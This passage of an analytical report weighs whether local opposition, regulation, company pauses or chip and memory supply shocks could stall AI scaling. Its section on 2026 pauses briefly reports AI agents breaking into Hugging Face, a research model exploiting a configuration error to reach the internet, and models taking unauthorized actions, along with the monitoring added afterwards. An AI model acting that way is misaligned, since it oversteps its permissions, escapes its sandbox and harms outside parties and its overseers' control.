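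Comparing blocked capacity with construction requires converting dollars into gigawatts. Two of the projects in that report have both figures, and each works out to $10 billion per gigawatt, probably excluding chips. With chips, the rough costs in the previous section come to $37 billion per gigawatt. The $198 billion blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026 would therefore be roughly 5 to 20 gigawatts.

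That is a lot compared with what gets finished, but modest compared with what developers plan. Nearly 6 gigawatts came online worldwide in 2025, according to the research firm Sightline Climate in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Other estimates of the build-out are much higher. Ontiveros and colleagues expected the US alone to add 21 gigawatts in 2026. The US pipeline grew from 93 to 241 gigawatts during 2025, and about 80 gigawatts of that was under active development, according to Wood Mackenzie (2026).

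Most of the 5 to 20 gigawatts was probably delayed rather than lost. In Data Center Watch's first report, blocked projects made up 28% of the total value of blocked or delayed projects. The same share in 2026 would mean 1.5 to 5.6 gigawatts blocked in six months, before subtracting projects that reappear elsewhere.

It is too early to see the effect of local opposition in completed data centers. Sightline puts typical build times at 12 to 18 months, so most sites refused in early 2026 would have opened in 2027 or later. The 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over the past year therefore provides almost no evidence about the effect of this year's refusals.

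Even a permanent loss of planned capacity need not cause a stall. If opponents stopped 10% of planned capacity every year, and plans kept growing at the same rate, new capacity would be 10% below plan each year but would grow just as fast. A six-month delay to every project would put the build-out six months behind, but it would then continue at its old pace. Opposition would cause a lasting fall in the growth rate only if the share of capacity it stopped, or the length of the delays, kept rising.

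A developer who relocates may have to apply for a new grid connection, which can take years, and only some places have enough power, water and land. Carolina Journal quotes Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank, who doubts that local moratoria will have much practical effect, because the market has already narrowed the choice of sites. But refusals in the few suitable places would do far more damage than the same number spread at random.

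Projects sometimes go ahead despite opposition. Fortune (2026) reports that construction of a $16 billion data center started weeks after residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against it. Building can also move abroad, as it did after Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. By the time Singapore began accepting applications again in 2022, developers were turning to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, partly because of the pause and partly because land and power were cheaper there.

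### When local refusals became a national stall

In June 2015 the British government told English councils to approve wind turbines only in areas that a local plan had marked as suitable, and only if the developer had addressed the concerns of affected residents. In practice, a few objectors could block a project. By one widely quoted count, England approved just 16 new turbines from 2016 to 2020, 96% fewer than in the previous five years. The government also ended new subsidies for onshore wind at about the same time, so the planning rules don't explain the whole drop. A new government removed the planning rules in July 2024.

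Approvals of onshore turbines in England almost stopped, but the UK's onshore wind capacity still grew from about 9 gigawatts at the end of 2015 to about 15 at the end of 2023. Projects that already had permission went ahead, and Scotland, which sets its own planning policy, kept approving new ones. Developers could also build offshore, where capacity roughly tripled over the same period.

Local opposition can hold up construction when developers can't easily go elsewhere, as with US transmission lines. Construction of high-voltage lines fell by more than three-quarters between 2013 and 2024. Disputes over who pays account for part of the fall, but a long line also needs permission all along its route. Missouri regulators rejected the Grain Belt Express, a planned line of about 800 miles from Kansas to Indiana, in 2015 and 2017, the second time because it lacked the consent of counties on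 the route. They approved it only in 2019.

A transmission line is easier to block than a data center because every county it crosses must agree. If a line crosses 20 counties and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A data center needs only one willing county, so even if half of all counties refuse, a developer who tries three has about an 88% chance of finding a site. Both calculations assume that the counties decide independently. A statewide moratorium breaks that assumption because it closes every site in the state at once.

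Opposition to American solar farms is probably the closest comparison. The journalist Matthew Yglesias has argued that data centers face much the same opposition as solar farms and apartment buildings. By mid-2025, Columbia University's Sabin Center had counted more than 450 counties and municipalities with severe restrictions on renewable energy. Yet annual additions of large solar farms roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024. Wind additions fell by about two-thirds, but expiring tax credits, higher costs and slow grid connections also hurt wind.

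### Cancellations and moratoria as warning signs

Confusing announced, delayed and cancelled data centers can make a slowdown look much bigger than it is. An announced project may have no land, permit or power. A delayed project still has a developer, while a cancelled one has been refused or withdrawn, though it may return. In February, for example, Sightline found that up to 11 of the 16 gigawatts due to open in 2026 showed no signs of construction. It expected 30% to 50% of the year's projects to be late and blamed power constraints and equipment shortages as well as opposition (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*).

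Cancellation counts are a weak warning sign because they rise when developers propose more projects, even if the share that fails stays the same. Cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, while the US pipeline more than doubled. The increase looks like a false alarm so far, although the canceled data centers would not have opened yet. At best, the count gives a year or two of notice, and it would be more useful if it excluded projects that developers moved elsewhere.

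The number of moratoria has also been a poor predictor of stalls. Local restrictions on renewable energy spread while solar boomed, so they were a false alarm. They also spread before wind additions fell, but wind's other problems may have caused the fall. In England, a single national rule caused most of the slowdown, so counting local bans would have missed it.

The capacity that moratoria cover matters more than their number. The top tier alone of the list of large projects kept by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, contains 66.4 gigawatts, mostly data centers. That is more than three times the highest estimate of the capacity that opponents blocked or delayed across the US in the first half of 2026. A long pause on grid connections in Texas would therefore be a much stronger warning of a stall in AI scaling than another hundred small-town moratoria.

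## Regulation of the technology itself

Rules on the technology itself usually cover a whole country, so they are harder to escape than a county's refusal of a site, after which a developer can try the next county. Such rules can shrink the market by banning a use, add cost and delay to every unit, or deny producers something they need.

### The ban on supersonic flight over land

In April 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because of the sonic boom. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that entered service in 1976, could fly at full speed across the Atlantic but not between New York and Los Angeles. Airlines had once held options on more than 70 Concordes, but only 14 entered service.

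The ban was only one of the reasons. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their Concorde options in January 1973, before the final rule. The airlines may have expected the ban, since the FAA had proposed it in 1970. But Concorde also burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and oil prices rose sharply later that year.

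Airliners had stopped getting faster by about 1960, so the ban did not start the plateau, but for half a century it blocked the most obvious way to end it. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to replace the ban with a noise standard.

### Why US nuclear construction slowed

US reactors became much more expensive after the late 1960s. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) puts the cheapest reactors of that period at $600 to $900 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars and without interest. Reactors still under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cost $1,800 to $11,000. Construction times grew from about five years to more than ten. Utilities cancelled about 120 reactors, nearly half of all they had ordered, including every one ordered from 1974 to 1978.

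Safety rules were part of the cause. When a rule changed during construction, the builder had to redesign the plant and sometimes redo finished work. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) linked safety requirements to about a third of the increase in the direct cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, between 1976 and 2017. That estimate doesn't cover the rest of the plant. They also found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise in plant costs from 1976 to 1987. Some of that supervision probably existed because of the rules, so a third may understate their effect.

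Delay also costs more when interest rates are high. If a utility spends the same amount each year until a plant opens, borrowing adds about 13% to the bill over five years at 5% interest, and more than doubles the bill over twelve years at 12%. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler made a related criticism of Lovering and colleagues in 2017, arguing that cost figures without interest leave out much of the added expense of slow construction.

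Meanwhile, utilities needed fewer plants because growth in US electricity use fell from about 7% a year, enough to double use in a decade, to about 3% after 1973. Utilities cancelled dozens of reactors before Three Mile Island. They had also ordered reactors far larger than any then operating, and kept changing the designs. South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly, saw its costs fall, according to Lovering and colleagues, who worked at the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute.

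Safety rules therefore explain much of the cost increase, but weak demand and expensive borrowing probably explain more of the cancellations. A similar cost increase would hurt AI less while demand is growing quickly and a data center takes under two years to build.

### Chip export controls as a live test

In October 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightened the rules a year later (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023).

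Stockpiles delayed the effect of the controls. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, built its best chip of 2025 with processor dies made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects those stocks to run out in 2026, four years after the first controls. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an accelerator, now limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Its manufacturing partner also can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which limits each chip's performance. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

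In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data center by that measure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, or 5.6 times as much power, and gets about 2.6 times as much computing from each watt. Together these differences account for the 14-fold gap in capacity.

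The controls are a good explanation for the efficiency gap, because they keep Huawei from using the best manufacturing processes. The difference in size has more possible causes. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* argues that China is short of chips rather than electricity. About a quarter of the racks in the wider Horinger area are reportedly empty, which suggests that power and buildings aren't the constraint, but the racks could also be empty because demand is weak. Epoch AI's estimate can't settle the question because it is partly based on how many chips Huawei sells, so it already assumes a shortage.

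Chinese companies may also have less money to spend. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that Chinese industrial policy allocates chips inefficiently, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites unreliable software for Chinese chips.

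Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* supports tighter controls by quoting DeepSeek's chief executive, who has said that chip bans, not money, are the problem. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* provides better evidence. It reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for data centers in Southeast Asia, and that the US returned the applications without acting on them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips also supplied about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. The applications and the smuggling show that Chinese companies want more chips than they can get legally. The controls are probably the main reason for China's shortage, but Horinger alone is weak evidence of that.

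Judging by a single site also exaggerates the gap between the US and China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US and about 10% to China, a sevenfold difference. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites an Institute for Progress study projecting that the computing power available to Chinese companies will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million by the end of 2027. That growth is slower than the recent 2.6-fold annual growth in world capacity, but it is far from a plateau.

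Export controls have so far held back China's computing power much more than its models. Chinese models trail American ones by about 6.5 months, even though the US has about 16 times as much computing power for training. The Institute for Progress attributes the small gap partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The US is now trying to close one of the remaining gaps. Since November 19, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that gives a Chinese company access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign chips make up about a fifth of China's supply. It expects a delay of just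 over a month by the end of 2028 for every tenth of that rented capacity the rule stops. A six-month delay would therefore require stopping about half of it, and enforcement is uncertain. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, which could become a large loophole.

### What current AI laws can stop

The European Commission gained the most direct legal powers over frontier developers in August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information about general-purpose models, fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue and order a model off the European market. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, roughly the cost of one of today's largest training runs. Losing the European market could cost much more, but the Act doesn't cap training compute, and the company could still train models elsewhere.

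California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. These duties cost little compared with a training run. The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force.

Governments can act without new laws. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to one of its models, according to ChinaTalk. Some details remain secret. Like the supersonic ban, such a restriction limits where a company can sell its product without restricting what it can build.

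### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies themselves imposed the clearest interruptions to frontier training in 2026. Most of these interruptions affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

OpenAI's first pause came after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) training of its latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer, restarting it on August 28. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research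 and product work continued.

OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

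Anthropic paused some work after its models took unauthorized actions in three incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and paused the riskier RL environments for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* says this interruption was probably smaller than OpenAI's.

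| Company | What it paused | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models for release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Largest planned RL run | Until August 28 |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, some longer |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Undisclosed |

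None of this shows up in the compute trends, and it probably wouldn't. The companies paused some uses of their chips, but data center construction continued. Even if OpenAI had done no training during the 25 days of its two main pauses, its training compute would be only about 10% below trend, assuming fivefold annual growth. Outside estimates of training compute for closed models are too rough to detect that difference.

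Capability data show no slowdown either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, up from 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is slightly faster than the recent trend of 14 points a year. But much of Astra's development came before the pauses, so later models will be a better test of the pauses' effect.

The new safeguards may cause more delay than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the model activity it covers. If that applied to all training, a developer could do about a sixth less training with the same chips, which would set it back about six weeks at fivefold annual growth. Like the delays from local opposition, this would cause a stall only if the burden kept rising.

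Competition makes a much longer pause less likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel large enough, because people keep finding new reasons to think China is catching up. Export controls could in theory make a pause easier by widening the lead, but she argues that they could just as easily become another reason to keep racing.

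### Bills, incidents and pledges as warning signs

The cases below give a rough idea of how often an early sign led to a binding limit.

| Sign | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FAA proposal on supersonic flight, 1970 | Ban | 3 years |
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Pause in new operating licenses for reactors | Almost immediate |
| Proposal for the EU's AI Act, 2021 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 5 years |
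| Voluntary AI commitments at the White House, 2023 | Duty to report the largest training runs, revoked in 2025 | 3 months |
| California's AI safety bill SB 1047, 2024 | Veto, then a weaker disclosure law | 2 years |
| House vote to control rented chips, 2024 | Agency rule | 2 years |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Voluntary pause at OpenAI | Days |

Three of the seven led to a binding limit on building, operating or selling the technology: the supersonic ban, the licensing pause and the rule on rented chips. The EU's powers could become a fourth if the Commission uses them to remove a model. Three in seven is probably too high a share, because the table leaves out the many forgotten bills. In 2025, US state legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI and passed about a hundred, few of which concerned frontier models.

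A bill is therefore a weak sign of a coming stall, though it can give years of notice. A serious incident gives far less notice but can change behavior within days. Pledges are the least informative of the three. For example, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate in February 2026, but still paused some training that summer.

A bill's failure is also little assurance that regulation won't follow. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had backed a law on rented chips, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to control them. The department then issued a rule without such a law, and the rule took effect three days later.

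Even a final rule can go unenforced. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

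## Chip supply shocks and single-supplier stages

The leading accelerators (chips built for AI calculations) all depend on the same few suppliers. A fire, an earthquake or a shortage of parts could therefore delay supplies to every country at once, whereas export controls keep advanced AI chips from one country. Such shocks have hit chipmaking several times since the 1990s, and the industry usually recovered within months, but AI chips may be harder to protect.

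### How an accelerator gets made

Nvidia and AMD design their own accelerators. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon's Annapurna Labs develops Trainium chips with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of these designs and makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. It prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. TSMC then cuts the wafers into logic dies, the parts that do the calculations.

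The dies also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix had 58% of the HBM market by revenue in early 2026, and Samsung and Micron had 21% each, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). TSMC mounts the dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using an advanced packaging method called CoWoS. The package sits on a base whose insulating film comes almost entirely from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company. Contract manufacturers then build the finished accelerators into servers.

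The lead times below are approximate.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Main places | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | US | 2 to 3 years for a new chip |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | 12 to 18 months from order to delivery |
| Logic wafers | TSMC | Taiwan | 3 to 5 years for a factory |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Japan | About 3 years for a new plant |
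| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 1 to 2 years |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, US | Months |

TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packages it about eight weeks before. If wafer production stopped but packaging continued, new accelerators would keep arriving for up to four months.

### What limited production in 2025

In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and HBM had been the main limits on accelerator production. It inferred chip volumes from company revenues, and TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but errors in these estimates are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

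AI companies' large shares of HBM and CoWoS packaging don't by themselves show a shortage, because hardly anyone else buys either, and AI companies would take most of both even if the factories had spare capacity. The buyers' behavior is more convincing evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. By contrast, a designer short of logic dies could outbid phone and PC makers for existing capacity.

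Packaging was the tighter limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity during 2025, to about 70,000 wafers a month. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, citing the research firm TrendForce, forecasts 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, which would narrow the supply gap from about 20% to 10%.

HBM became the tighter limit during 2025, partly because newer accelerators carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. The four designers spent $30 billion more on components in 2025 than in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI also expects advanced logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years, as AI takes a larger share of it.

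### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM is a type of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers, and the same companies make both. Micron has said HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. As the makers moved production to HBM, ordinary memory ran short too.

DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, but shipments had grown only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high, partly because sales shifted towards expensive HBM. Price growth is now slowing. Contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter and at most 5% a quarter by late 2027, according to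 EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

High memory prices can slow AI by leaving less money for everything else. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the major cloud providers' capex will grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. For every $100 of capex in 2025, the providers would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. After paying for memory, they would have $105 left in 2026 and $95 in 2027. Spending on logic chips, buildings and power would therefore fall by about 9% in 2027, even as total capex rose by half.

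TrendForce published that forecast in August, and memory's share could be smaller if prices rise more slowly than predicted. But the calculation shows why capex is now a poor measure of how much hardware companies are adding.

Memory makers have plenty of money to expand, but new plants take years to build. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter, about twice the minimum it plans to spend on new capacity in all of 2026, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). The company broke ground on an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in August 2026 and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2029.

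Forecasts of when the shortage will end vary, even from the same person. In July SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said that demand would exceed supply even after 2030 and that 2027 would bring the industry's worst shortage ever (권, 2026, *곽노정 "2027년 메모리 공급난 역대 최악"…美·日·동남아 팹 검토*). In August he expected supply and demand to become more balanced after 2030. SK Hynix benefits if customers expect a long shortage, because they are then more willing to sign long-term contracts, which now cover over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The research firm Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around mid-2027, but they could stabilize at a high level while supply remains short.

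Forecasts disagree on whether DRAM supply will grow or shrink. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. TrendForce expects shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. TrendForce's forecast is more plausible, since makers are adding capacity and moving to denser chips. The predicted drop may instead describe the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

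The shortage has not stopped AI's growth so far. World computing capacity has grown a little more slowly over the past year than in 2025. The shortage may explain some of that difference, but the estimates are too rough to tell.

### Five earlier shocks

| Shock | Supply affected | Price or delivery time | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resin plant explosion, 1993 | Over half of the world's chip-packaging resin | Memory modules roughly doubled | Under 6 months |
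| Taiwan earthquake, 1999 | Over half of contract chipmaking | Memory chips rose about 70% | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Thai floods, 2011 | Nearly 30% of quarterly hard-disk shipments | Average drive price rose 28% | 2 to 3 quarters for output, longer for prices |
| Chip shortage, 2020–22 | Demand outran output | Delivery times roughly doubled | About 2 years |
| War in Ukraine, 2022 | About half of chip-grade neon | Chinese neon price quadrupled | About a year |

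In July 1993 an explosion shut a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan that made epoxy resin for chip packages. Within days, distributors were asking $65 to $72 for a memory module that had cost $33, Tech Monitor reported at the time. The publication attributed the increases to panic, because other resin makers had spare capacity and large computer makers had stockpiles. Sumitomo restarted the plant before the end of the year.

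In *Fire at SK hynix Plant in Wuxi, China*, Handy argues that the explosion had a larger effect, turning a mild memory shortage into a severe one that lasted until the end of 1995. But he attributes the shortage's length to other causes, and says the industry found alternatives to the resin within a week.

The 1999 earthquake stopped Taiwan's chip factories mainly by cutting their power. TSMC had full power again on the fifth day and reached 90% of normal wafer output on the eighth, according to Semiconductor Digest. Memory prices rose from $14.50 a chip to as much as $17 by the day after the earthquake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Quick Rebound Expected for Taiwan Economy* (1999). They peaked at about $25 and fell to about $10 during October, judging by The Register's *October DRAM price round-up* (1999). The two price reports may cover slightly different chips, but buyers who stocked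 up at the peak lost money.

The chip shortage of 2020–22 had several causes. Carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, then found that electronics firms had taken the production capacity they gave up. A winter storm in Texas and a factory fire in Japan made the shortage worse. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that carmakers lost production of 7.7 million vehicles in 2021. Yet world chip sales grew 26% that year, so the shortage hurt some buyers badly without stalling the chip industry.

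Ukraine supplied about half of the neon that chipmakers used in their older lithography lasers. The main Ukrainian producers stopped work after Russia's invasion in February 2022, but chip factories kept running on stockpiles, recycled gas and neon from new suppliers. Some chipmakers had prepared after neon prices spiked in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea.

### The flood and the slowdown in hard disks

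The Thai floods are the hardest of the five cases to interpret, because hard-disk progress did slow at about the same time. Thailand made around 40% of the world's drives, and world shipments fell by nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2011. The research firm IHS iSuppli found that the average price of a drive rose from $51 to $66, and retail prices for some models more than doubled.

Before the flood, the price per gigabyte had fallen by roughly 30% a year. At that rate, a 28% price increase set buyers back about eight months. Factories had largely recovered by mid-2012, but prices fell more slowly than before for years afterward, which suggests that the flood was not the only problem.

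The lasting slowdown had a physical cause. A hard disk stores each bit in a small group of magnetic grains. Fitting more bits on a disk requires smaller grains, but heat can flip the magnetization of very small grains and erase the data. More stable materials prevent this but need a stronger magnetic field than a tiny recording head can produce. Storage density grew about 40% a year in the 2000s but only about 10% to 15% a year in the 2010s. One solution, drives that briefly heat the disk while writing, reached large-scale production only around 2024.

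Mergers also reduced competition. Western Digital and Seagate each agreed to buy a rival in spring 2011, before the flood, leaving three hard-disk makers. This probably kept prices higher, but it doesn't explain the slowdown in density growth, which had started before the flood.

### Why most shocks faded, and why AI is more exposed

Inventories gave the industry time to respond. In 1993 most chip companies had enough resin for one or two months. Companies with little inventory suffered sooner. Papadakis (2006), in *Financial performance of supply chains after disruptions*, found that losses at Dell, which built PCs to order, began very soon after the 1999 earthquake. AI chip designers hold some inventory, but they can't easily add to it while HBM is sold out. Accelerators are also poorly suited to stockpiling because they soon lose value when newer models come out.

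The resin users of 1993 could also switch suppliers, but buyers of HBM and CoWoS packaging have no comparable option. All the HBM makers are short of capacity, and Kwak says SK Hynix now customizes its products at least partly for each buyer, according to Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*. Customization makes switching slower. Even before the worst of the shortage, Samsung needed well over a year to get one generation of HBM approved for Nvidia's accelerators.

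When supplies run short, high prices and customer loyalty usually determine who goes without. Moore (1999), in *Chip woes worse?*, reported that small PC makers were likely to suffer first after the earthquake and giants like IBM last. AI companies have benefited from this process by outbidding phone and PC makers for logic chips and ordinary memory. They already buy nearly all HBM, so they mostly bid against each other for it. Higher prices can still lead memory makers to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but that takes time.

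AI companies can build more accelerators from a limited memory supply by putting less memory in each. Nvidia is reportedly considering cutting the HBM in each Rubin Ultra accelerator by a third, which would in theory let the same memory supply 50% more of them. Each would hold less data, so useful computing capacity would grow by less than 50%.

An accident also does more damage when supply is already tight. The DRAM market was already entering a shortage in 2013. A fire that year at an SK Hynix plant that made over 10% of the world's DRAM wafers raised spot prices by about 20%, according to Evertiq (2013). A similar fire at a major HBM plant today would leave accelerator makers with almost no spare supply.

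### A Taiwan conflict would be a different problem

Most temporary interruptions to chip production do less harm than a lasting shortage that limits growth, provided the factories survive. Suppose computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, or 119-fold over five years. If an interruption stopped growth for one of those years, capacity would still grow 46-fold. If a shortage cut growth to 1.5-fold a year for all five years, capacity would grow only about eightfold.

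Earthquakes now disrupt chip production less than they once did. The strong quake of April 2024 cost TSMC $92 million, and equipment in badly shaken areas took three days to return to normal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*. I-Connect007's *DRAM Manufacturers Gradually Resume Production* estimates that the quake reduced that quarter's DRAM output by less than 1%.

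A war or blockade could last much longer. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in its first year, and a blockade about half as much. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, estimated that losing Taiwan's contract chipmaking for a year would cost electronics makers $490 billion in revenue, and that replacing that capacity permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. That estimate predates the AI boom, so the cost would probably be higher now.

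Neither estimate measures the effect on AI. Existing data centers outside Taiwan could keep running, but a year without new accelerators would leave world computing capacity about 60% below its current trend. TSMC has started making AI chips in Arizona, which could reduce the loss, but when Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer made there in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. If Taiwan's factories were destroyed, the interruption would become a stall lasting years.

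### Delivery times, spot prices and inventories as warning signs

Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, are the least reliable of the three. They jumped in 1993, 1999 and 2013, as did neon prices in 2022. None of these jumps preceded a lasting slowdown in computing, and most came after the accident, too late to warn of it. Contract prices react less to panic. Their rise over several quarters of 2026, while shipments stayed almost flat, is much stronger evidence of a real shortage than a few weeks of high spot prices.

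Longer delivery times can increase orders even when buyers use no more chips than before. A company that uses 1,000 chips a week needs 12,000 on order if delivery takes 12 weeks, and 24,000 if delivery slows to 24 weeks. The extra orders lengthen the queue further. Some buyers also place the same order with several suppliers and later cancel the duplicates.

The 1993 resin scare shows the effect on a small scale. In July, US chipmakers received $112 of orders for every $100 of chips they shipped. By October the figure had fallen to $100. The Semiconductor Industry Association thought fear of a shortage had inflated the summer's orders.

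A much larger shortage followed in 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *Parts Shortages Take Huge Toll on Tech Sales* reported that Compaq's chief executive called it the worst parts shortage in memory. In 2001 world chip sales fell by about a third, and the network equipment maker Cisco wrote off over $2 billion of inventory. Delivery times lengthened again in 2020–22, and chip sales fell in 2023. Both times, demand fell roughly a year after the long waits. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that long delivery times are at least as much a sign of a coming glut as of a supply limit.

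Inventories indicate how long buyers could keep operating if supply were interrupted. A US government survey found that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to under five in 2021, so even short delays could disrupt factories. But companies report stocks only quarterly, and the survey's results came out in January 2022, long after carmakers had begun closing plants. Low stocks are also little help in predicting when a shortage will end.

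PC makers are still buying large amounts of memory because they expect tighter supply in 2027, while phone makers are using up older, cheaper stocks, according to Financiarul's *Serverele AI împing în sus prețurile memoriilor*. Part of today's demand may therefore disappear once buyers stop worrying about shortages. Construction schedules are a better guide to HBM supply than any of these signs. A new plant takes about three years to build, so plants that haven't broken ground by now will add little before late 2029.

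## Heat and data-movement limits in chips

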